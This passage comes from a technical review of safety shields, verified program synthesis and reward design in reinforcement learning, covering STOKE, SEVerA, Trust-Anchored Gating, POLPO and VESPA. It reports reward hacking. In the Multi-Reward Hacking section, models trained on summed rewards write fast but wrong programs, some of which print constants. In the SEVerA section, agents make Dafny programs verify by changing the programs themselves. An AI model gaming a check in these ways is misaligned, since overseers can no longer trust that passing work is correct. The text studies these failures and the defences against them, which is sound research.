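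Suppose the limit on total risk is 10%, and a run goes left or right with equal probability. Each branch offers a harmless action and a risky one that causes harm 20% of the time.

| Where the policy takes the risky action | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | yes |
| Left only | 10% | yes |
| Right only | 10% | yes |
| Both branches | 20% | no |

No set of permissions allows exactly the three safe policies. It must allow the risky action on the left to keep the second policy and on the right to keep the third, but then it also allows the fourth, which is unsafe. This cannot happen when the risk limit is zero, because a safe policy then has no risk in any branch it can reach, and combining such branches adds none.

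Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) turn this into an impossibility proof in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Their example has five states: a start, two middle states, a harmless end and a bad end. From the start, the run moves to each middle state with probability 1/2. In each middle state, one action always leads to the bad end and another avoids it. The probability of reaching the bad end must not exceed 50%.

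Suppose a policy would take the harmful action in both middle states, and the run reaches the first one. If the shield blocks the action there, it also interferes with a policy that takes the harmful action only in that state, which is safe because its total risk is 50%. If the shield allows the action, it must interfere in the second middle state, because otherwise the original policy is certain to reach the bad end. It then also interferes with a policy that takes the harmful action only in the second state, which is safe too. So no shield can make every policy safe without interfering with some safe policies.

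Remembering the past does not help, because the safe and unsafe policies behave identically up to this point and differ only in what they would do in the branch that did not occur. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model with this problem.

The result applies to shields, which must work for any policy without examining it in advance. A designer who has the whole policy can still calculate its total risk and admit or reject it, and can still search for the best policy within the risk limit. But the intermediate step, a single set of permissions that contains all safe policies and no others, no longer works in such models.

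### What probabilistic shields can still guarantee

Some earlier shields judge each action separately and allow it if it leaves nearly as good a chance of avoiding harm as the safest action. Cano Córdoba shows how small risks can then add up. Suppose one action causes harm 10% of the time and otherwise returns to the same state, while another leaves that state permanently with a 1% risk of harm. Leaving immediately is safest and avoids harm 99% of the time. Taking the first action once and then leaving avoids harm 89.1% of the time, which is 90% of the best possible. A shield with a 90% threshold therefore allows the first action every time, and a policy that keeps repeating it is certain to cause harm eventually.

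Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep track of risk along the whole run:

- The *optimistic* shield calculates total risk as if the policy would act as safely as possible in every branch that did not occur. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let unsafe ones through. In the example with the 10% limit, it allows the risky action in both branches, because each one alone uses exactly 10%.
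- The *pessimistic* shield does the calculation as if the policy would act as dangerously as possible in the other branches. It makes every policy safe, but it may block safe ones. Here it blocks the risky action in both branches.
- A *saturated* shield is also safe for every policy, and it could not allow any further policy without losing that guarantee. One saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Others divide the limit by letting the policy take the risky action with some probability on each side.

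Every MDP has a saturated shield, but some have several, and choosing between them can require knowing the reward. Suppose the risky action earns 3 points on the left and 5 on the right, and the harmless actions earn nothing. A shield that allows the risky action only on the left permits an average of at most 1.5 points, while one that allows it only on the right permits at most 2.5. Both shields are safe, and neither can allow more without becoming unsafe, so a designer who fixes the permissions before considering the reward may exclude the best safe policy.

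Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes a complete saturated shield in general, but they can approach one. They start from a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of an agent's choices and permit each one that keeps the shield safe. The order matters because early permissions use up the limit. The shield can also learn from its own runs, but it must add permissions only after a run ends. Otherwise it could allow the risky action on the left in runs that go left, and on the right in runs that go right. Each updated shield would be safe, but the total risk would be 20%.

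Their experiments measured the share of an agent's choices that each shield allowed, which shows how much freedom the agent had but not how much reward it earned. In a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, an agent trained only for reward fell into the pit 12.5% of the time. When the limit on the risk of falling was 20%, this agent was already safe, yet the classical shield, which permits only the safest actions, allowed just 2% of its choices. The shield built from logs allowed 96.8%. When the limit was 10%, the shield built from logs allowed 20.2%, and the risk of falling reached the limit.

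In a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, a shield that checks each action separately allowed every choice a similar agent made, and the risk was 47.9%. The shield built from logs kept the risk to 1% and allowed 79.2% of choices, only slightly more than the classical shield's 77.1%. In a drone-delivery task with an agent that acted at random, the shield built from logs and the classical shield both allowed 72.2% of choices, even with a risk limit of 20%.

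## Should safety and performance be handled in two steps or in one score?

The exact methods in the previous section need a finite model. The space of possible programs is usually infinite, so a search can't compute every safe program and then choose the best. It considers candidates one at a time, and its designer must decide how to use the safety specification and the performance score to judge each one. In a two-step design, a candidate must pass a safety check before its performance score counts. In a one-score design, the search adds a measure of correctness to a measure of performance and looks for the best total.

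The evidence favours two steps for deciding which program to accept. The evidence on how to search is more mixed, because a search that learns nothing from rejected candidates may never find one that passes. In most of the experiments below, a program passes if it gives correct results, and performance means speed.

### How a weighted sum can put a wrong program first

Suppose a program's score is $w c + (1 - w) s$, where $c$ is the share of tests it passes, $s$ is a speed score from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight on correctness. A correct but slow program has $c = 1$ and $s = 0.2$. Two faulty programs have $s = 0.9$, and one fails 5 of 100 tests while the other fails 1.

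| Weight on correctness | Correct, slow | Fast, fails 5 tests | Fast, fails 1 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
| 0.9 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 0.981 |
| 0.95 | 0.960 | 0.948 | 0.986 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.989 |

The correct program ranks first only if $w / (1 - w)$ is greater than the difference in speed divided by the share of tests failed. To rank it above the program that fails 5 tests, $w / (1 - w)$ must exceed 14. The threshold rises to 70 for the program that fails 1 test and to 7,000 for a program that fails one test in 10,000. A weight that is high enough for one fault can therefore be too low for a rarer one.

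Setting $c$ to 1 if the program passes every test and to 0 otherwise solves this problem. Any weight above 0.5 then ranks every passing program above every failing one, as a lexicographic order would. But a program that fails one test now gets the same credit for correctness as one that fails them all, so the score no longer shows whether a search is getting closer to passing them all.

### STOKE: a sum to guide the search and a proof to accept the result

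Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, describe STOKE, a tool that rewrites short pieces of machine code to make them faster. It gives each rewrite $R$ of an original program $T$ the cost

$$c(R; T) = \text{eq}(R; T) + \text{perf}(R; T).$$

The first term is 0 only if the two programs do the same thing on every input. The second is meant to be lower for faster programs, and STOKE estimates speed by adding up each instruction's typical delay (latency). The search makes random changes, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two. It always keeps a change that lowers the score and sometimes keeps one that raises it, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a program that no single change would improve.

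Proving that two programs are equivalent was too slow to do at every step of the search. STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests a second, but fewer than 100 proofs. It therefore runs each rewrite on a set of tests, 32 by default, counts the wrong bits in the output, and attempts a proof only when no bits are wrong. Counting bits also gives partial credit to rewrites that are nearly right.

Adding errors and latency into one cost lets a gain in speed offset wrong output. A rewrite with one wrong bit on each of 32 tests has a lower total cost than a correct rewrite if it saves more than 32 units of latency. STOKE uses this sum to guide its search, but avoids returning such a program by picking the lowest-cost result from those that satisfy the correctness condition.

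The sum did not work well enough on its own, even as a guide. An early version of STOKE could turn unoptimised code into the equivalent of a good compiler's output, but it rarely matched code written by experts. Schkufza and colleagues explain that expert code often uses a different algorithm, which no series of small, correct changes can reach. The search could in principle get there by building the new algorithm next to the old one, with the score worsening all the way, and then deleting the old one, but this is extremely unlikely.

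The search therefore has two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and ignores speed, so it can find correct programs that look nothing like the original. The optimisation phase starts from a correct program and scores candidates on both correctness and speed. It may pass through incorrect programs on the way to a faster correct one.

STOKE found a version of a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library that was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the gcc compiler's output at full optimisation, and slightly faster than the experts' version.

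But partial credit can mislead the synthesis phase. One task was to round a number up to the next power of two. In binary, a power of two has a single 1, so a program that always returns 0 gets only one bit wrong on each test. That program scores as almost correct but contains nothing a search could build on. Synthesis failed on three of the 25 tasks, this one and two similar ones. The optimisation phase still found good code for all three, because it could start from the original program.

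### SEVerA: a proof that survives training

SEVerA, by Banerjee and colleagues, is a two-step design for agents, which here means programs that call AI models while they run. A language model writes the agent, and training then adjusts the parameters of the models inside it. This training could invalidate an ordinary safety proof, since a model with new parameters can give different answers.

Write $S$ for the space of possible agents with all their parameter settings, $E$ for a fixed set of training examples, and $R$ for the reward. In the notation used so far, SEVerA looks for

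$$f^* = \arg\max_{f \in S} \; \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(x, y) \in E} R(x, y, f(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(x, f(x)) \text{ for every } x \in D.$$

Here $y$ is the known answer for $x$, if there is one, and $D$ contains every valid input. The condition $\Phi$, the agent's *contract*, must hold on all valid inputs, while the reward is an average over only the examples in $E$.

The system works in four stages:

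1. **Proposing guarded calls.** A language model called the planner decides which model calls the agent needs and gives each one a guard with its own small contract. The guard asks the model for up to five answers and returns the first that meets this contract. After each failure, it adds the failed conditions to the next prompt. If all five answers fail, the guard runs a *fallback*, a simple program with no trainable parts that a verifier has already proved to meet the contract.
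2. **Searching for a program.** The planner combines the guarded calls with ordinary library functions into a complete program in Dafny.
3. **Proving the contract.** Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the program meets $\Phi$, relying on the small contracts of the guarded calls. Each guard keeps its contract whatever the model inside it produces, so the proof holds for every setting of the model's parameters. If the proof fails, the planner receives the parts of the program that failed and tries again.
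4. **Training.** A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase the reward. It needs no safety constraint, because no parameter setting can break the proof.

SEVerA tries this up to ten times, keeps the verified agents, and returns the one with the highest reward on $E$.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to recover the formula $\sqrt{1.23x}$ from noisy data. The contract requires the output to be at least $x^{0.8}$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1, and at least $\sqrt{x}$ when $x$ is 1 or more. The planner first proposed $ax + b$, with guards that keep $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected this program, which would always output 0 if $a$ and $b$ were both 0 after training.

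The planner also proposed $a x^d$, with guards that keep $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8. This program provably meets the contract for every permitted $a$ and $d$. When $x$ is below 1, an exponent of at most 0.8 keeps $x^d$ at or above $x^{0.8}$. When $x$ is above 1, an exponent of at least 0.5 keeps it at or above $\sqrt{x}$. Multiplying by $a$ can't lower the result, since $a$ is at least 1. Training then used the data to choose one of these safe programs, with $a = 1.11$ and $d = 0.503$, which is almost exactly the right formula.

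The guarantee still depends on users supplying correct contracts for the library functions and on the translation from Dafny to Python preserving what the program does. The search can also fail. In 2 of 35 formula-recovery tasks, SEVerA found no program that it could verify.

### When does the guard cost no reward?

A guard replaces some of the model's answers, so it could lower the reward. Banerjee and colleagues prove that it need not do so under three conditions:

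- On every valid input, any answer that meets the contract earns more than any answer that breaks it.
- The contract contains no "for all" or "there exists" conditions, so a program can check any particular answer against it.
- Some program with no trainable parts meets the contract on every valid input and can serve as the fallback.

Then for any model, with any parameters and any prompt, some agent meets the contract and earns at least as much total reward on $E$ as the model. If the model breaks the contract on any example in $E$, that agent earns strictly more.

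The proof adds a guard that checks the model's answer against the contract. If the answer meets the contract, the guard returns it and the reward stays the same. If the answer breaks the contract, the guard returns the fallback's answer, which gets a higher reward by the first condition. The fallback can be poor at the task, as long as its answer gets a higher reward than a violation.

The theorem shows that such an agent exists, but not that the planner will find it or that it will do better outside $E$. The first condition also excludes the cases where acting safely lowers the score. Suppose a customer-service agent scores 0.9 for a refund that company policy forbids and 0.2 for politely refusing. Replacing the refund with the refusal then lowers the score by 0.7. The guard should still replace it if the policy is a hard rule, but no theorem can guarantee that enforcing such a rule won't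 lower the score.

One of SEVerA's tasks does not quite meet the first condition. The agent must add proof hints to a Dafny program without changing the program, and it earns 1 if the result verifies and 0 otherwise. An answer that changes the program earns 0, but so does one that leaves it unchanged and fails to verify. The guard still can't lower the reward, since no answer earns less than 0, but it might not raise it.

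### What the contract added

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on several kinds of task. HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench are collections of programs that need proof hints. GSM-Symbolic contains school maths problems whose answers must be valid symbolic expressions. In τ²-bench, an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline, and every action must follow company policy. The table gives the share of test tasks that each system completed.

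| Task | Best earlier system tested | SEVerA without the contract | SEVerA | Violations without the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 81.6% | 79.2% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% | – | 66.0% | – |
| τ²-bench, shop | 42.2% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 10.3% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 25.5% |

SEVerA with the contract had no violations on any of these tasks and completed more of them than SEVerA without it. This is the best evidence here that a safety rule can help a search find better programs. Without the contract, agents sometimes made a Dafny program verify by changing the program itself, which the contract prevented.

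The fallback explains little of the improvement. On the airline tasks, it produced the final output 21.6% of the time, but excluding those cases only reduced SEVerA's lead over the earlier system from 13.2 points to 9.7. Feedback from failed checks mattered more. When the guard on HumanEvalDafny requested new answers without including the failed conditions, the completion rate fell from 97.0% to 88.8%, close to the earlier system's 86.9%. So most of the gain there came from using the rule to give feedback on failed answers as well as to reject them.

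Some of the test sets were small. The percentages for the airline tasks fit a test set of 38, so SEVerA completed 20 tasks and the earlier system, Agent-C, completed 15. When Agent-C used the much stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Qwen3-8B, it scored 47.3%, only two tasks behind SEVerA. On GSM-Symbolic, the percentages fit 31 and 21 correct answers out of 47.

The fourth stage was also tested less than the other three. SEVerA did no parameter training on the Dafny tasks, because the model's parameters were not public, or on τ²-bench, because training on long conversations was too expensive. On GSM-Symbolic, training with a reward that combined success at the task with meeting the small contracts raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%. Rewarding only the contracts gave 55.3%, and rewarding only the task gave 61.7%. A combined score is safe at this stage because the guards stay in place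 whatever the model learns.

On the airline tasks, the proof covers every possible request, but SEVerA compared its verified agents by their reward on only 10 training tasks. An agent that can complete half of all such requests will complete between 3 and 7 out of 10 about 90% of the time. SEVerA could therefore easily choose the worse of two verified agents, even though both proofs are correct.

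### What happens when training rewards speed and correctness together

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs that were both correct and fast. A program earned 1 point for passing every test and another for finishing within a time limit. Some correct programs could meet a limit of 60 milliseconds. None of the correct programs the models wrote for the test problems met a limit of 3 milliseconds, so only incorrect programs could earn the speed point.

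The table shows the share of 185 test problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts. The two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, have roughly 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

| Training reward | 1.7B, 60 ms | 1.7B, 3 ms | 4B, 60 ms | 4B, 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.6% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Correctness only | 32.5% | 32.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Correctness plus speed | 9.6% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
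| Speed counts only if correct | 35.5% | 33.5% | 59.5% | 58.5% |

Adding the two rewards left every model worse than before training, even when fast and correct programs existed. Some of the resulting programs printed a constant without reading their input.

Li and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which a language model can either guess or try carefully. A guess is always fast and is correct 10% of the time. A careful attempt is correct 91% of the time and fast 10% of the time. If being correct and being fast are worth 1 point each, a guess earns 1.1 points on average and a careful attempt earns 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that in their model, training on any *symmetric* combination of the two rewards, meaning one that treats them alike, leads to guessing, regardless of how the language model behaved at the start. This holds whenever neither reward guarantees the other and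 careful attempts sometimes fail. In one simulation, the language model began with 45% careful attempts and 5% guesses. Careful attempts became more common at first, and then guessing took over.

Giving correctness a higher weight may help less than the raw rewards suggest. If correctness earns 0.9 and speed earns 0.1, a guess averages 0.19 and a careful attempt 0.829. But GRPO, the usual training method, does not use these values directly. It collects several answers to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation.

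Suppose the model writes eight programs for a hard problem, all of them wrong and two of them fast. The two fast programs get a training signal of $\sqrt{6/2}$, or about 1.73, whether speed is worth 0.5 points or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores cancels the weight. Two correct programs among six slow, wrong ones would get the same signal. A small weight on speed therefore doesn't keep training from rewarding fast, wrong programs on hard problems.

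Li and colleagues tested the 0.9 and 0.1 weights on maths problems, with an extra reward for either short answers or negative ones. They made the reward for negative answers deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the right answers were negative. In three of the four runs, the model scored far below one trained on correctness alone. With the reward for negative answers, the smaller model solved 4.0% of problems instead of 48.1%, while the larger model solved 61.6% instead of 63.4%. The harm done by the same weights and reward therefore depended heavily on the model.

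Their defence, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), counts the extra reward only when the main one is present:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda R_{\text{fast}}}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong program earns 0, a correct but slow program earns 0.5, and a correct and fast program earns 1. In the simple model above, training with this reward always ends in careful attempts if those attempts have any chance of success beyond the cases where an answer earns both rewards.

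TAG also chooses the main reward. It trains a copy of the model on each reward separately and picks the reward that changes the model's behaviour least, on the theory that a reward with an easy shortcut will change it a lot. TAG picked correctness in every test. But a small change does not prove that a reward measures the right thing, and a designer who already has a safety specification does not need a procedure to choose the main reward.

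TAG's gains in speed were modest. For the 4B model with the 60-millisecond limit, the average running time fell from 486 milliseconds with correctness alone to 434 with TAG. The share of programs that were correct and faster than a human-written solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5%. Summing the rewards raised this share to 20.1%, but the model solved far fewer problems overall. For the 1.7B model, TAG's share was 9.9%, slightly below the 10.3% from correctness alone.

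### When a gate gives too little to learn from

Gated rewards have become a common way to train models to speed up code. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rewritten program receives zero reward if it fails any test. Otherwise, its reward is its speedup over the original, so a program that runs twice as fast receives 2. Copying the original always receives 1, which gives the model a safe default, much like SEVerA's fallback, and any correct improvement receives more. Because the gate is a set of tests rather than a proof, a program with a fault that the tests miss can still receive the full reward.

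A gate can also be too strict. To save computing time, the same method gives 0 to any program that takes more than three times as long as the original. A correct program that takes four times as long therefore earns the same as a wrong one, instead of 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares reward designs and warns that one gated design can give a correct but slow program the same reward as a failure. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a reward that required both goals at once did badly for a similar reason. On the maths problems with the reward for negative answers, the smaller model reached 38.7% with this reward, compared with 49.4% with TAG.

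The more serious problem is that no program may pass the gate. If all eight programs for a problem are wrong, a gated reward gives each of them 0, and the model learns nothing from them. Rewarding the share of tests passed would provide a signal, but it would again let better performance make up for failed tests, as a weighted sum does.

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from partial success without deciding how much each test is worth relative to the others. One program counts as better than another only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. If program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3, and program C passes only test 1, then A is better than C, but B is not comparable with either.

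Their method, POLPO, gives each program a score $s$ based on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than a fixed reference model. These scores determine the probability of every complete ranking of the programs. Training then raises the total probability of the rankings that agree with the known comparisons. Three rankings put A above C: ABC, ACB and BAC. Their probabilities add up to

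$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_C}}.$$

B's score has dropped out, so training favours A over C without favouring or penalising B.

A small experiment shows how much this can matter. The model had to write a version of FizzBuzz, an exercise in which a program replaces multiples of one number with "Fizz", multiples of another with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". It filled in three rules, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. There are $177^3$ (about 5.5 million) possible programs, and only two are correct for the standard exercise. Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate test.

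In all five runs on each of three versions of the task, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program, after about 100,000 attempts on average. With a reward for passing all 60 tests, no run reached 90% within 512,000 attempts, which is unsurprising because random guessing would find a correct program about once in 2.8 million attempts. With a reward for the share of tests passed, three of the five runs succeeded on two of the versions and one of the five on the other.

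In the version with 3 and 11, a high share of tests passed can hide a failure. The only number up to 60 that is a multiple of both is 33, so a program can get it wrong and still pass 59 of 60 tests, or 98.3%. After 153,600 attempts, models trained on the share of tests passed averaged 98.07% on that measure, but their chance of handling 33 correctly was 0.03%, compared with 99.28% for POLPO.

The gains were smaller on ordinary programming problems. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, a 0.6-billion-parameter model passed every test on 44.7% of problems with POLPO, 42.5% with the share-of-tests reward and 41.5% with the all-tests reward. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.9%, 66.6% and 66.5%, and these gaps are not much larger than the variation between training runs.

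POLPO helps a search reach the admitted set, but it can't rank the programs in that set because it treats all programs that pass every test as equal. Adding speed as another test wouldn't give correctness the priority over speed that a safety rule requires. A slow correct program and a fast wrong one would each pass a test that the other fails, so POLPO would leave them unordered. It also learns nothing from a group of programs in which none is better than another, as Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge.

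### Skipping programs that cannot win

Joint search can also discard many programs at once, an advantage that does not depend on partial credit. CEGIS stops when one program passes, but a search for the best program must still consider the others. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani, 2023) reduces this work by calculating an upper limit on the performance of a whole group of programs. If the limit is no higher than the score of a program already found, the search can discard the group.

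The example program decides whether one mouse is sniffing another by checking whether the distance between them is at most some threshold. In the training data, the mice are 100 units apart in one video frame, where the right answer is no, and 65 apart in the next, where it is yes. Every threshold from 50 to 75 gets the first frame right, and some also get the second right, so their accuracy lies between 50% and 100%. Every threshold from 0 to 50 gets the second frame wrong, so none can exceed 50% accuracy. Once the search has tried a threshold of 70, which gets both frames right, it can discard the range from 0 to 50 without testing any value in it.

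Mell and colleagues use no separate safety rule, and their guarantee of finding the best program applies only to the examples given. But the same idea would work in a search with a safety rule. Suppose the best program admitted so far takes 20 steps on average, and a calculation shows that every program in some group takes at least 25. The search can then skip the group without checking whether any of its programs are safe. A strict procedure that verifies every candidate before measuring its speed would have to run proofs or tests on every program in the group.

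This shortcut can't lead the search to choose an unsafe program, because the search must still prove its final choice safe. It also can't rule out the best admitted program, as long as the limit is correct for the inputs that matter. If the calculation covers only small inputs, the search may discard a program like Split, which outperforms Scan only on longer rows of shelves.

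## In reinforcement learning, does a high return pick out the provably safe policies?

König and colleagues tested whether a designer could find provably safe policies by training many and keeping those with the highest returns. Their verifier could not prove that any of six policies with nearly perfect returns would stay safe for the required 200 steps. The reward in that task stops at the first violation, so a badly designed reward does not explain the result.

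### How to follow every run at once

The task is CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right along a track to keep a pole upright. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. Each of these four numbers starts between −0.05 and 0.05. The policy earns 1 point per step, for up to 500 steps, until the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The safety specification is that neither happens in the first 200 steps.

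The policies are decision trees. Each branch compares one of the four numbers with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. Every leaf therefore covers a box-shaped region of states in which the policy always does the same thing. VESPA, the system that König and colleagues built, uses this structure for *reachability analysis*, which calculates where the policy could take the system, one step at a time:

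1. Start with a box that contains every possible start state.
2. Cut the box along the tree's thresholds, so that the policy takes a single action in each piece.
3. For each piece, calculate a new box that contains every state the action could lead to.
4. Drop any box that lies inside another box that the same action produced.
5. If a box extends into the unsafe states, stop and return it as a counterexample. Otherwise, go back to stage 2, until the analysis has covered 200 steps.

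Each new box contains every state that its piece could lead to, so no real run can leave the boxes. If all the boxes stay within the limits for 200 steps, every run does too, so a "safe" verdict is a proof.

An "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, as with the program that computes $x - x$. Suppose a cart's position and speed both lie between 0 and 1, and each step adds the speed to the position. The new positions range from 0 to 2, so the new box includes a cart at position 2 with speed 0, although only a cart with speed 1 can reach position 2. If this impossible state falls on the other side of one of the tree's thresholds, the analysis also follows an action that the policy would not take in any real run.

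On CartPole, the typical box was at most 0.02% too wide after one step, but these errors add up. König and colleagues split the start states that led to the first apparent violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, the proof then got past the step where it had failed.

VESPA can also use *zonotopes*, which in two dimensions are shapes such as parallelograms. Their slanted sides can preserve the link between position and speed, but cutting them along a tree's thresholds is no longer exact. Which shape works better depends on the task.

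### Nearly perfect returns without a proof

König and colleagues trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, which trains trees directly on the reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural network. The current tree plays the game, and the network supplies the action it would take in each state the tree reaches. The next tree trains on all the examples so far, with more weight on states where a wrong action would lose the most reward.

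König and colleagues chose three policies from each group, each with an average return of at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes. The verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof reached only step 27. Some may still be safe, especially since the verifier sometimes ran out of memory. But König and colleagues found actual episodes in which two of the six break the rule before step 200. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen start states.

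At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of including a failure. The failures lower the average return by less than 0.0001 points, so a tester cannot detect them from the average either.

As with the faulty version of Scan, the gap comes from averaging. A policy with a true average of exactly 500 would almost never fail, but a policy can average 490 even if about 3% of its episodes end at step 200. A safe policy can also have a much lower return than an unsafe one. For example, a policy that keeps the pole up for exactly 250 steps from every start state meets the 200-step rule with a return of only 250. A search that ranked policies only by return would choose the policy that averages 490 and occasionally fails.

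A proof that covers only a few steps can miss the same failures. Bastani and colleagues had proved a CartPole tree safe for the first ten steps, using a simplified, linear model of the physics. All six of the later policies also pass at ten steps. For a toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues sought a guarantee with no time limit by trying to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Their tree had a perfect score, but the verifier still found a starting state from which the tree lost. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, leaving the policy unchanged.

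Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, found a similar gap in a much larger group. They trained 780 neural networks to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map, and kept only networks that succeeded at least 96% of the time in training. A verifier then checked six properties. Three ruled out driving into an obstacle when another direction was free, and three ruled out loops such as turning left and right forever. Only two of the 780 networks had all six properties, although the reward included a penalty for collisions. The collision checks covered every possible sensor reading, however rare, so the result does not mean that the other 778 networks would often crash the robot.

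Return is still useful for discarding bad policies. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) tracked reward and a measure of safety during training. On CartPole the two followed a similar trend, as expected, since a policy that has learned nothing soon lets the pole fall. But on robot navigation and robot arm tasks, trained models with similar success rates behaved very differently on the safety properties.

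### Repairing a policy with counterexamples

VESPA uses its counterexamples to retrain the policy. No action can recover a pole that has already fallen, so on CartPole VESPA traces each unsafe box back ten steps, along the actions that led to it. Half of the new training episodes start in these earlier regions, and the rest start normally. The verifier then checks the new policy, and VESPA keeps that policy if the proof reaches at least as far as before. For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same loop with only normal starts.

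They also tested both loops on MountainCarContinuous, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill on the right. The rule is that it must reach the top within 200 steps from every start position. VESPA divides the start positions into 16,384 intervals and tries to prove the rule for each one.

| Average result | Before repair | With counterexamples | With normal starts only |
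|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCarContinuous: start intervals proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCarContinuous: runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCarContinuous: return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Counterexamples helped most early in the repair. On CartPole, two rounds of repair with counterexamples extended the proofs as far as ten rounds without them. But none of the 48 CartPole runs reached a proof for all 200 steps, and 40 ended because the verifier ran out of memory. On MountainCarContinuous, most runs succeeded even without counterexamples. The 60 runs there started from only six distinct policies, so they are better evidence of how reliable the repair is than of the range of policies it can fix.

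### Why did return fall in one task and rise in the other?

A policy that never lets the pole fall obeys the CartPole rule and earns 500 points, the maximum, so the rule itself does not require a lower return. If the search space contains a tree that does this, the best safe policy earns as much as the best policy overall, and any loss in return comes from the search method.

König and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is the length of the training episodes. Episodes ended at step 200 during repair, but the return is measured over 500 steps. Suppose a policy lets the cart drift by 0.01 units per step. The cart is still on the track at step 200, so the drift isn't penalized in training. But the cart goes out of bounds at about step 240, and the policy loses more than half of the possible return.

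This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Both loops cut episodes short, yet return fell by 73 points with counterexamples and by only 19 without them. The cut may have done more harm with counterexamples because episodes that started in the middle of a run got only the remaining steps. Spending half of the training on rare situations may also have lowered return. Repeating the repair with 500-step episodes would help separate these explanations.

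Other details also suggest that the longer proofs did not cause the loss in return. When the proofs reached an average of about 85 steps, policies from the loop with counterexamples had an average return of 445, compared with 477 for those from the loop without them. With counterexamples, the median return at the end was 492, so a minority of very poor policies pulled the average down to 423. VESPA could keep those policies because it did not consider return when selecting policies on CartPole.

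On MountainCarContinuous, the reward favours reaching the top quickly and the rule sets a deadline for getting there. A policy that was too slow from some start positions could therefore improve on both measures by getting faster.

Neither task shows what happens when the most rewarding behaviour breaks the rule. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this, although it measures safety instead of proving it. It compares nine methods that learn from recorded data, and counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stays within a limit. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the worst episode in the data and 1 is the best. For a running robot with a speed limit, the highest return was 1.04 overall and 1.01 among safe policies. For a robot that had to press buttons, the figures were 0.69 and 0.13.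 Among the policies these methods found, requiring safety therefore lowered the best return only slightly in the first task but by most of its value in the second.

Part of such a loss can come from being more cautious than the rule requires. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on data with the violations removed. A language model wrote a cost function from a description of the danger, and was told to treat states close to the danger as unsafe too. Adding this to an existing method, FISOR, raised the number of tasks within the cost limit from 0 to 15 out of 17, but lowered the average return from 0.50 to 0.14.

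On one task, CarGoal1, the cautious policy had a return of 0.13 and used 2% of the permitted cost. QPT, a method by Hu, Wang and colleagues, had a return of 0.60 and used 44%. QPT could learn from recorded violations, and the two return scales may differ somewhat. Still, the gap suggests that the cost limit left room for a much better policy.

### Equally safe policies can have very different returns

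Returns among safe policies also varied widely on tasks other than Hopper Velocity. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared eight training methods, including their own, FOCAL. The table shows four tasks on which three methods had a measured cost of 0.00. A simulated robot must obey a speed limit in the first two tasks and circle without crossing a boundary in the other two.

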